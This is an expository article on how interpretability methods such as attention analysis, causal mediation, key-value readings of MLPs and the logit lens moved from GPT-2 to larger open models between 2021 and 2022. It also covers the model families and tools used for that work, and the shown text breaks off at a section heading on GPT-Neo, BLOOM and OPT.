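# Carrying interpretability methods from GPT-2 to multi-billion-parameter models, 2021–2022

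## How transformers work and what had been learned from GPT-2 by 2021

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Interpretability researchers try to find out how the network arrives at those probabilities by reading the numbers it computes along the way, or by changing some of them and observing the effect on the output. Before 2021 they did most of this work on GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI published in 2019, or on smaller models. The largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In 2021 and 2022 several groups applied the same methods to models of roughly 3 to 66 billion parameters. All of these models are transformers, and each method reads or alters a particular part of the transformer.

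### The parts of a transformer

The prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), illustrates how the parts of a transformer work. A model that has learned where the Space Needle is should continue with "Seattle".

The model first splits the prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has 50,257 entries in GPT-2. Some words become several tokens, but here each word can count as one. Each token has an embedding, a vector learned in training, and the model adds to it another vector that marks the token's position. The sum, which has 1,600 entries in the largest GPT-2, is the token's hidden state before the first layer. At this stage, the hidden state for "downtown" contains no information about the Space Needle.

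Each layer then updates every hidden state by the same rule:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is a token's hidden state after layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention heads, and m(l) is the output of its MLP, a small feed-forward network. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running sum the residual stream and treat it as a channel between layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream by a linear projection and adds its output back in. That output stays there unless a later layer cancels it. In 2024 *Talking Heads* gave evidence of such channels in two trained models, where early layers write features into a few directions of the stream and later layers read them out.

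The additive rule makes experiments easier. Experimenters can compare hidden states across layers, because they all have the same number of dimensions, and can swap one term of the sum while leaving the others alone. Reading the stream directly is harder because so many neurons write to it. Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by 100 to 1.

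Attention is the only step that moves information from one token to another. A head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for that token and each earlier one. It takes the dot products of query and keys and turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The head then sums the tokens' value vectors with those weights:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key vector. A last matrix projects the result back into the residual stream. In GPT-2 a token can draw only on itself and on what came before it, so "downtown" can receive information from "Space Needle" but not the other way round. As Elhage and colleagues stress, the choice of which tokens to draw on is separate from the choice of what to copy from them. A plot of attention weights shows only the former.

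The MLP processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, which widens it (to 6,400 entries in the largest GPT-2), applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by another matrix to return the vector to its original width. The entries of the widened vector are the layer's neurons. The model applies layer normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size, before both the attention step and the MLP. In GPT-2, the MLP's input includes what attention added in the same layer. Some later models compute attention and the MLP in parallel, a difference Meng and colleagues had to account for.

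After the last layer, the model normalises once more and multiplies the hidden state of the final token, "downtown", by the unembedding matrix. This gives 50,257 scores, called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, which a softmax turns into probabilities. If the model predicts correctly, "Seattle" has the highest probability. Attention must have moved information about the Space Needle to the last position by then, but the update rule does not specify in which layer this happened, or whether the information arrived as "a tower" or already as "Seattle".

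### Why researchers studied GPT-2

To answer a question like that, a researcher needs the model's weights. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 in four sizes (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). OpenAI worried about misuse, so it released them in stages during 2019, with the largest coming about nine months after the smallest.

| Model | Parameters (paper) | Layers | Hidden state width | Heads per layer | Weights public |
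|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 117M | 12 | 768 | 12 | February 2019 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | May 2019 |
| GPT-2 large | 762M | 36 | 1,280 | 20 | August 2019 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,542M | 48 | 1,600 | 25 | November 2019 |

OpenAI's release posts give slightly higher counts for the same models (124M, 355M, 774M and 1,558M), and later papers use either set.

In June 2020 OpenAI (2020) offered GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, through an API, a "text in, text out" service that takes a prompt over the internet and returns a completion. Its stated reasons were revenue, the cost of running models of that size, and the ability to cut off misuse. Microsoft got a licence for its own products that September (OpenAI, 2020), but this did not help outside researchers. They could send GPT-3 the Space Needle prompt and see whether it returned "Seattle", but could not inspect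 or replace a hidden state in layer 20. Until larger open models of this type appeared, GPT-2 was therefore the natural choice for studying a model's internals. Its four sizes also allowed a modest test of scale, since they share a design and training data but differ about thirteenfold in parameters.

### Attention heads with recognisable patterns

Much early interpretability work started with attention weights, probably because they are easy to plot. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, ran GPT-2 small over 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and measured where each of its 144 heads attended. Some heads were very simple to describe. Head 11 in layer 4 attended to the previous token almost regardless of the text. Another attended to words in repeated phrases, much like the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues later described. Head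 0 in layer 9 put 43% of its attention on nouns, compared with 21% for the average head. The five heads most focused on determiners such as "the" were all in the first four layers, and the five most focused on proper nouns were all in the last three.

The study also shows how such descriptions can mislead. Vig and Belinkov scored each head by how much of its attention joined words in a grammatical dependency, such as a verb and its subject. The previous-token head scored highest, at 0.42, but it hardly responds to content. Neighbouring words in the corpus are in a dependency 42% of the time, so a head that always attended one token back would get the same score. The first token of the sentence received 57% of all attention, apparently as a default when nothing else was relevant, and they excluded this attention from the analysis.

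Results on other models were similarly mixed. Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, studied BERT and RoBERTa, models that fill in missing words instead of continuing a text. They found heads that track single types of dependency, but none that parses whole sentences significantly better than a trivial baseline. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) described removing heads from translation models, a different kind of experiment from plotting them. It reported that a few specialised heads contributed most to translation and that the rest could be removed.

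### Causal mediation analysis of gender bias

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues criticized methods that only read a model's internal states, mainly probing classifiers. A probing classifier is a small model trained to predict a property, such as part of speech, from hidden states. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the language model uses it.

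Vig and colleagues borrowed mediation analysis from medical statistics. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect on the disease from its effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. Vig and colleagues treated a neuron or an attention head as the mediator.

Their worked example uses the prompt "The nurse said that". The model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect of the swap is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or roughly 92.6. To get the indirect effect of one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set that neuron to the value it took in the "man" run, and measured how far the ratio moved. For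 the direct effect they did the reverse, with "man" in the prompt and the neuron held at its "nurse" value.

The experiments on attention heads used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". In GPT-2 small, changing ten of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and the first six heads that the search selected came from layers 4 and 5. Vig had earlier linked one of the three strongest heads to pronouns just by looking at attention plots, so in this case the intervention supported the visual impression.

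Changing about 4% of neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and more than half of these were in the embeddings and the first layer. But in GPT-2 small, the effects of changing neurons one at a time summed to only 4.0, while changing them all together had an effect of 112.3, so testing neurons individually would miss nearly all of the effect. Even at this size, the search took so much computation that Vig and colleagues selected neurons in sets of 96.

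Vig and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On one set of pronoun sentences, the total effect was 0.25 in GPT-2 small, 0.77 in medium, 0.75 in large and 1.05 in XL, compared with 0.07 in an untrained copy of the small model. A few heads accounted for most of the effect in every trained GPT-2. In BERT, the effect was similarly concentrated under one method of scoring the continuations but not under another. Neuron effects were spread across layers differently in all five models outside the GPT-2 family, and Vig and colleagues wrote that they had no compelling theory of why.

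### MLP layers as key-value memories

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, yet they had received far less study than attention. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed an account of what they do. Leaving out constant terms, an MLP layer computes

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Each row of K is a key. Its dot product with the input x, after the nonlinear function f, gives a coefficient that measures how well the input matches that key. Each row of V is a value, and the layer outputs the sum of all values weighted by their coefficients. One neuron is one key with its value. The formula is nearly the same as the one for attention, except that the coefficients need not add up to one. This resemblance was known before 2020, and *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) traces it to the inventors of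 the transformer. Geva and colleagues went further by examining what the keys and values contain.

Instead of GPT-2, they used a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters that other researchers had trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys and, for each one, retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings from the training data that gave it the highest coefficient. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25, and found at least one for every key. Keys in layers 1 to 9 mostly matched surface features (one in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes"), while those in later layers more often matched topics, such as television shows in layer 16.

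Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the unembedding matrix, as if it were a final hidden state, and checked whether the top token was the actual next word in the text that best matched the corresponding key. Agreement was close to zero up to layer 10 and rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but still a small share of the values. The test also assumes that every layer's output can be read in the same way as the last layer's, which Geva and colleagues themselves call naive. This assumption also matters for the logit lens, which applies the same multiplication to intermediate hidden states.

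A single memory rarely determines a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual value in it. This evidence already made the phrase "the neuron that stores X" doubtful. The experiment also included no interventions, such as switching off a key to see whether the prediction changed. The key-value view has lasted nevertheless. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares it with a much newer tool, networks that researchers train to break hidden states into simpler features.

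### Kinds of evidence, and what "holding at scale" can mean

These studies, and the ones that followed on larger models, rest on four kinds of evidence.

- Decoding translates an internal vector into something readable, for instance by applying the unembedding to it or by training a probe. It can establish that information is present at some point in the network, but not that the model uses it.
- Attribution gives each component a score for its share in an output, often by computing how sensitive the output is to that component. It can establish which components are worth testing, and the ranking may change with the scoring formula.
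- Intervention changes a hidden state, a head or a weight and compares the output before and after. It can establish that the component matters for the inputs tested, though not what the component computes.
- Observation over training compares saved copies of a model from different points in its training, to see when a structure and an ability appear. It can establish that they arrive together, which is suggestive, but a common cause could produce both.

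A report that some GPT-2 result "holds at scale" can mean three things. It may mean only that the method still runs, in that the larger model fits in memory and the procedure returns usable numbers. It may mean that the same pattern appears, for example that a handful of heads again accounts for most of an effect. Or it may mean that the same explanation is true, so that the larger model produces the behaviour by the same steps as the small one. The method of Vig and colleagues ran on BERT, but whether the pattern appeared there depended on the scoring. Even when a pattern recurs, the explanation may still differ. A bigger model could easily contain a head with a dependency score of 0.42 that, again, only attends one token back.

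Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) hypothesize in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to predict better as its input gets longer. They rate their evidence as strong and causal for small models without MLP layers, but medium and correlational for large models. Their argument for large models relies partly on continuity. The measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones, so the simplest guess is that the mechanism stays the same. That may well be right, but different mechanisms could produce similar measurements.

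## The open models and software used for interpretability

Testing whether a GPT-2 result holds in a larger model requires a larger model with public weights, and these were still scarce in the spring of 2022. When they wrote *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) knew of only five freely available models or model families larger than GPT-2, not counting models that use only part of their parameters for each token. The largest had 13 billion parameters, and one of the five did not run with the code its developers had published.

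EleutherAI, a grassroots research group, built GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and, later, Pythia, all of which interpretability researchers came to use. Black and colleagues named interpretability and AI safety among their reasons for publishing weights. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 because it feared misuse, but Black and colleagues argued that secrecy does too little to prevent misuse and mainly keeps outsiders from studying the models.

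Meta trained OPT to match GPT-3 in size and performance. It released every size up to 66 billion parameters publicly and offered the 175-billion-parameter model to researchers on request (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, *OPT*, 2022). BigScience, a large research collaboration coordinated by the company Hugging Face, built the multilingual model BLOOM. Most of these models are available through Hugging Face's website and software library. The contributor list in *BLOOM* (2022) has a heading for evaluation and interpretability. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) instead retrained the two smaller GPT-2 models in a project called Mistral, unrelated to the French company Mistral AI.

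| Family | Released | Parameters | Layers | Training data | Position encoding | Attention and MLP | Intermediate checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (for comparison) | 2019 | 124M–1.5B | 12–48 | WebText | Learned vectors | In series | None |
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B | 12, 24, 32 | The Pile | Learned vectors | In series | 30 or more |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6B | 28 | The Pile | Rotary | In parallel | 30 or more |
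| Mistral (Stanford) | August 2021 | 124M and 355M, five of each | 12, 24 | OpenWebText | Learned vectors | In series | 610 per model |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20B | 44 | The Pile | Rotary | In parallel | Every 1,000 steps |
| OPT | May 2022 | 125M–66B; 175B on request | 12–64; 96 | Books, news, Reddit, part of the Pile | Learned vectors | In series | A few, for three sizes |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 560M–176B | 24–70 | ROOTS (multilingual) | ALiBi | In series | 8 or more |
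| Pythia | April 2023 | 70M–12B | 6–36 | The Pile | Rotary | In parallel | 154 per model |

The checkpoint counts for GPT-Neo, GPT-J and BLOOM come from Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*. They treated EleutherAI's first three releases as one family and gave each family the count of its member with the fewest checkpoints. For OPT they found fewer than ten public checkpoints, all for the 2.7B, 6.7B and 13B models.

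The Pile, which appears in five rows of the table, is EleutherAI's collection of more than 825 GiB of text from 22 sources, including academic papers, source code, books, subtitles and web pages. WebText, GPT-2's training set, contained only web pages.

### Position encoding and parallel layers

Two of the columns describe changes to the transformer itself, and both affect what an interpretability result can mean.

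GPT-2's learned position vectors enter the residual stream at the start, so any later layer can read them there. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B add nothing to the stream. Each attention head instead rotates its query and key vectors by angles that grow with the token's position. If R(m) is the rotation for position m, then the dot product of a query q at position m with a key k at position n is

(R(m) q) · (R(n) k) = q · R(n − m) k

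With the rotation, position affects an attention score only through the distance between the two tokens. Each pair of entries in the vector rotates at its own speed, so some pairs distinguish neighbouring tokens and others distinguish tokens far apart. According to EleutherAI's model card, GPT-J rotates 64 of the 256 entries in each head's vectors, and GPT-NeoX-20B also rotates a quarter. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which does not change the vectors but lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the tokens.

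The same attention pattern can have different explanations in GPT-2 and GPT-J. The GPT-2 head that attends to the previous token almost regardless of the text could find that token by matching position vectors in the residual stream. GPT-J has no position vectors, so a head with the same attention plot would have to rely on the rotation applied to its queries and keys.

The other change concerns the order of operations within a layer. Writing LN for layer normalisation, a GPT-2 layer computes

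a = Attn(LN₁(h))
h′ = h + a + MLP(LN₂(h + a))

and a GPT-J layer computes

h′ = h + Attn(LN(h)) + MLP(LN(h))

Each GPT-J layer runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so an MLP can't use the output of attention until the next layer. EleutherAI chose this design for speed, and it raised training throughput by about 15%. GPT-NeoX-20B was supposed to have the same layer design, but an oversight in the code gave attention and the MLP separate normalisations. Black and colleagues noticed too late to restart training, but found no difference in performance when they tested the variant at small scale.

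### Comparing GPT-2 XL with GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B

In 2021 and early 2022, the natural way to test a GPT-2 result on larger models was to move from GPT-2 XL to GPT-J and then to GPT-NeoX-20B, though these models differ in much more than size.

| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5B | 6B | 20B |
| Layers | 48 | 28 | 44 |
| Hidden state width | 1,600 | 4,096 | 6,144 |
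| Heads per layer | 25 | 16 | 64 |
| Entries per head | 64 | 256 | 96 |
| Attention and MLP steps in the longest chain | 96 | 28 | 44 |
| Tokenizer | GPT-2's | GPT-2's | New, built from the Pile |

GPT-J has four times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL but little more than half as many layers, and its layers are wider. Each GPT-J layer also runs its attention and MLP in parallel, so a computation can pass through only 28 attention or MLP steps in sequence, compared with 96 in GPT-2 XL.

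Differences in depth make it hard to compare results that name a layer. An effect at layer 14 is 29% of the way through GPT-2 XL but halfway through GPT-J. Researchers often convert layers to fractions of total depth, which is reasonable for a plot but assumes that a shallower model compresses every stage of its processing equally. If an effect appears at a different point in another model, the cause might be size, depth, the parallel layers or the training data, and comparing these three models cannot separate those causes. An effect that stayed in the same place would be more encouraging, because it would have persisted despite several changes at once.

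GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B both use rotary encoding and parallel layers and were trained on the Pile, but they differ in training code, number of training tokens and tokenizer. Black and colleagues joined the two with a dashed line in their plots to indicate that they are not one model at two scales. Unlike the GPT-2 tokenizer that GPT-J uses, GPT-NeoX-20B's tokenizer treats the beginning of a text like any other word boundary, and it has single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces. A name at the start of a prompt may therefore split into different tokens in the two models, which matters for any experiment that intervenes on a particular token of the name.

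Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers commonly use GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B as if they were a consistent series. They give the example of a 2022 study of memorisation by Carlini and colleagues, who used these models despite complaining repeatedly about the lack of suitable ones.

OPT was a better series for comparing sizes. Its nine models share a training corpus and most of a training recipe, and they range in size from GPT-2 small to GPT-3. OPT also keeps GPT-2's tokenizer, but its neurons use the ReLU function, which sets every negative input to exactly zero, so counts of active neurons in OPT and GPT-2 are not directly comparable. Training batches ranged from 0.5 to 4 million tokens depending on the model, and Zhang and colleagues changed the learning rate several times during the 175B run to recover from instabilities. The exact training data is not public, so researchers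 can study where in OPT a fact seems to be stored but cannot check how often it appeared in training.

Researchers can apply for access to BLOOM's training data, and the BLOOM models were trained on it in mostly the same order. When a training run diverged, BigScience rewound it and skipped the text that caused the problem. Biderman and colleagues note that nobody documented the resulting small differences between models.

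### Stanford's replications of GPT-2

All of these families have one model per size, so an interesting behavior in a GPT-2 small attention head might be a regular product of the architecture and data, or an accident of one training run. Stanford CRFM (2021) built Mistral partly to let researchers check this. CRFM trained five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's data. Each copy started from a different random seed and trained for 400,000 steps, with 610 checkpoints saved.

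The full set of checkpoints took up 22 terabytes. At first Stanford CRFM put only a small subset online and offered to mail the rest on hard drives. Its page *Download Models* later gave instructions for fetching individual checkpoints from Hugging Face, where each one is a branch of its model's repository.

The copies are not exact. Training kept crashing because attention scores overflowed the software's 16-bit numbers. The team found undocumented fixes in other projects' code and adopted two of them, computing the scores in 32-bit precision and scaling them down according to the layer's depth. Even then, some runs showed signs of what the team called "structural flaws", and it did not know whether other groups' models had the same problem. Someone who finds that a head is missing from one of the five copies would have to consider these possible flaws before attributing the difference to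 the random seed.

### Pythia

Pythia's designers tried to remove as many of these differences as possible. They chose an architecture that favored consistency across sizes over performance at any one size. All eight sizes use rotary encoding and parallel layers, although the usual advice was to avoid parallel layers below 6 billion parameters. The small models still performed as well as OPT models of the same size. All eight sizes also use separate matrices for embedding and unembedding, because earlier work suggested that this makes interpretability research easier.

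| Pythia model | Layers | Hidden state width | Heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 1.0B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 |

The team trained every model on the same text in the same order, in batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, for 143,000 steps or about 300 billion tokens. They saved 154 checkpoints of each model: one before training, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. Models of different sizes have therefore been trained on the same data at any given step, and a published tool reconstructs the contents of every batch. The team also trained a second copy of the suite on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents.

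Biderman and colleagues trained the Pythia models twice. In the first version, three of the model sizes used larger batches than the rest, and the learning rate fell to zero in the two largest models but only to a tenth of its starting value in the others. They did not expect these differences to change any finding, but they retrained all the models to remove them and replaced the public files at the end of March 2023. Studies from around that time may have used the older version, which is still available as v0.

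In the table of sizes, the 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of layers and heads but differ in width, as do the 2.8B and 6.9B models. The 1.0B and 1.4B models have the same width but differ in depth and number of heads. If an effect moves between GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, these pairs can help researchers test whether width or depth is responsible.

In one of several experiments with Pythia, Biderman and colleagues went back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training and repeated the rest with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. They did this for models of four sizes, then tested which pronouns the models linked to occupations. Stereotyped answers became less common at every size, and the 6.9B model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. Vig and colleagues had studied the same kind of bias by changing neurons in a finished GPT-2. Pythia let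 researchers change the cause in the training data and keep everything else fixed.

In another experiment, Biderman and colleagues counted how often the terms in a question had appeared in the training text before each checkpoint, and compared the count with the model's accuracy. The two became correlated after about 65,000 training steps in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, but mostly not in smaller models. Finding this pattern required both the suite's intermediate checkpoints and its range of model sizes.

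Some confounds remain in Pythia. The learning rate falls as the models get larger, from 0.001 at 70M to 0.00012 at 12B, and depth and width still change together in most comparisons. Pythia also has only one training run per size and dataset, so an odd result at 2.8B might be chance. Biderman and colleagues considered training more seeds but estimated that 25 would cost around $10 million. A later project, PolyPythias, trained additional seeds for the smaller sizes only. Pythia stops at 12 billion parameters, so claims about models with 20, 66 or 176 billion still depend on less controlled model families.

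### How hooks work

Researchers need a model's intermediate values as well as its weights, but the code that comes with a model takes in text, returns logits, and normally discards those values. PyTorch, the software library in which most of these models run, provides access to them through hooks. A hook is a function that the researcher attaches to one part of the model. When the forward pass (the computation from input to logits) reaches that part, PyTorch calls the function and passes it the current activation. The function can save a copy or return a different vector, which is then used in the rest of the forward pass.

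Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give a small example in which Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, receives the prompt "The truth is the". They attach a hook in layer 16, where the MLP's neurons feed into its second matrix, that sets three of the neurons to 10 at the last token. The model then inverts the meaning of its output, for instance producing "lie" instead of "truth". Afterwards they remove the hook so that it doesn't change later runs.

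Most of the methods in this field need little more than hooks that read or change a model's activations. The logit lens needs only a hook that saves the hidden state after some layer. Ablating a head requires a hook that replaces its output with zeros or an average. Activation patching, the kind of swap that Vig and colleagues performed with "nurse" and "man", takes two runs. One hook saves an activation in the first run, and another inserts it in the second.

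Saving activations with hooks is harder when the model does not fit on one GPU. If different layers are on different GPUs, a hook still receives a complete vector, but the researcher has to move saved vectors between devices. In large models, each matrix is often also split across several GPUs, so a hook running on one of them receives only a slice of the activation. The GPUs may also be in different machines, while the researcher's notebook runs on one.

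### Garcon

Anthropic had this problem early because its interpretability team wanted to study the company's largest models. In *Garcon*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the internal tool they built for it, about 1,000 lines of code on top of the company's existing infrastructure. A researcher gives Garcon a model's location, and it works out how many GPUs the model needs and starts a server with one process per GPU. One process receives the researcher's request and broadcasts it to the rest. All of them execute it together, and Garcon gathers the pieces of the result and sends them back.

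Garcon names the places in a model where a researcher can read or change a value, such as the MLP activations in layer 4. These places are called probe points. The functions attached to them work like PyTorch hooks, except that a researcher writes the function in a notebook and Garcon runs it on the server, next to the data. To find out what a neuron responds to, for example, the team runs up to millions of training examples through a model and keeps the ten that activate the neuron most. Garcon can maintain that list on the server, which Elhage and colleagues say is orders of magnitude faster than sending all the activations to the researcher's machine.

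By the end of 2021 Anthropic's team used Garcon for essentially all its interpretability work, even on models small enough for a single notebook, because using a server that was already running saved the time needed to load the weights. The team could intervene on large private models about as conveniently as outsiders could on GPT-2. Anthropic published a description of Garcon but not the tool itself, which depended on the company's own model code, so outsiders who wanted a similar tool for GPT-NeoX-20B, released in February 2022, had to write it themselves.

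### Ecco, baukit and TransformerLens

The public interpretability libraries of the period were built for researchers who already had the model running on their own hardware. Ecco, which Jay Alammar published in 2021, was mainly for visualisation. It could show in a notebook which input tokens most affected a prediction, group neurons that tended to activate together, and plot how a candidate word's rank changed from layer to layer. It was convenient for GPT-2 and similar models, but it loaded the whole model onto one device.

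David Bau's baukit (2022) is closer to a set of shortcuts for hooks. A researcher names a part of the model and gets its activation, or supplies a function to edit that activation, without writing code to attach and detach hooks each time. Because baukit works with ordinary PyTorch models, it can also work with one whose layers are on several GPUs, but the researcher must set that up separately. It cannot send an experiment to a model on someone else's machine.

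Neel Nanda, one of Garcon's authors, wrote EasyTransformer in 2022 after leaving Anthropic, and later renamed it TransformerLens. It brought much of Garcon's way of working to public models, but without the server. Its main convenience is converting models with different internal layouts into a standard format. In the original code, GPT-2 and GPT-J may use different names for the same component and arrange its weights differently. In TransformerLens, researchers can usually run an experiment written for one on the other by changing the model name. This helps them repeat a method across model families, but it doesn't remove the confounds between those families. Later versions can spread a model's layers over several GPUs.

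The conversion takes time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared four libraries on a machine with four high-end GPUs and found that TransformerLens took roughly three times as long as the others to load a model. For activation patching on Llama 3.1 8B, the four libraries' times were within about 6% of one another. On GPT-2 XL, TransformerLens also took nearly three times as long to patch, but the times were so short that few researchers would notice. The team concluded that anyone with their own hardware should choose a library by its features and convenience.

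### NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

The same group built a public counterpart to Garcon for researchers without such hardware. It consists of NNsight, a library for writing experiments, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation that runs those experiments on large models.

NNsight first records the researcher's code as a graph of operations instead of executing it line by line. Links in the graph show where the experiment takes a value out of the model and where it puts one back. NNsight can then run the graph on a local model or, with one added setting, send it to NDIF. The links have to follow the order of the model's computation, so an experiment can take a vector from layer 10 and insert it at layer 20, but it cannot use a value from layer 20 to change layer 10 within the same forward pass.

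Recording the experiment as a graph also makes it safer to share a model. Garcon lets its users run arbitrary code on the server, which is acceptable only among colleagues, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that each Garcon user needs a separate copy of the model. NDIF loads one copy and runs many people's experiments on it without permanently changing the weights. The largest model they describe is Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. NDIF splits its weights across many GPUs, sends the whole graph to each, and collects the results.

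Tests with OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters compared running a model on the researcher's own machine with using it remotely through NDIF. On the researcher's machine, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. NDIF had the model already loaded and added only a roughly constant communication delay, so it was faster from about 3 billion parameters upwards. NDIF was also compared with Petals, a system in which volunteers each host some of a model's layers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary prediction, but Petals was much slower for interventions because it had to send hidden states to the researcher's computer and back.

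NDIF gives no access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, although Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could adopt the same design. It is unclear how much access alone will change what people study. In their survey of 184 interpretability papers, 60.6% of those published since February 2023 still used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. They suggest that engineering barriers are part of the reason. That is plausible, but they had a service to promote. Many researchers also choose small models because the experiments are quicker and the results easier to follow.

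### Checkpoints and tools since 2025

Researchers can now study the training of more models. LAION's *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01* lists Pythia, PolyPythias, OLMo and DCLM as earlier projects with open training pipelines and intermediate checkpoints. Of these, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the most relevant to multi-billion-parameter models. Its second generation has models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, with public training data and thousands of checkpoints, so researchers can study training in models larger than the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters.

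LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets and models, took part in a project that varies the training data. For *open-sci-ref-0.01*, Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained models of 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters on eight datasets, with some models trained on as many as a trillion tokens, and released intermediate checkpoints. The Pythia models were trained only on the Pile, with and without duplicates. Researchers can use the newer models to check whether a structure in a Pile-trained model also appears after training on other text, at least at sizes close to GPT-2's.

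Tools have also moved beyond single activations. In May 2025 Anthropic, which had not released its earlier tool Garcon, released a library for open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The library produces attribution graphs, diagrams that partially show the steps a model took to reach an output. Anyone can explore these graphs on a public website, Neuronpedia, without writing code.

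## Reading predictions from intermediate layers

A researcher can use a hook that saves hidden states to follow a prediction as it forms from layer to layer. The method that needs the least computation is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). On the Space Needle prompt, for example, the lens would show the layer at which "Seattle" first becomes the top candidate.

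The method follows from the additive update rule. Write F(k) for everything that layer k adds to the residual stream, LN for the final layer normalisation and W for the unembedding matrix. For any hidden state h(l), the model's real output is then

logits = LN(h(l) + F(l+1) + … + F(L)) W

and the logit lens drops everything the later layers add:

LogitLens(h(l)) = LN(h(l)) W

The result is the prediction the model would make if all of its remaining layers added nothing.

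### The logit lens on GPT-2

The main example in the 2020 post ran the largest GPT-2 on part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract. In very early layers, the top tokens were sometimes nonsense. After that, they were often words of the right type, and the model's final prediction was usually near the top of the ranking by the middle layers. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", one early candidate was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". After "175", the early candidate was "million" and the final prediction was a comma, but the correct word was "billion".

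nostalgebraist was more surprised by how quickly the input disappeared. After a single layer, the decoded distribution looked more like the final output than like the input token. Readers pointed out that the measure used, KL divergence (the information lost when one distribution stands in for another), isn't a true distance and exaggerated the jump. A second set of plots showed that the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,257. Rare words could survive better. When a sentence about "plasma" repeated itself, GPT-2 predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the word reached the top only in the last few layers.

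The transformer's design doesn't guarantee that the lens will work. A model could rotate its hidden states at every layer and undo the rotations at the end, which would leave its predictions unchanged but make the lens output gibberish. nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. First, each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the same coordinates throughout. Second, weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both reasons apply to most transformers, so by this reasoning the lens should have worked on other model families.

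### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

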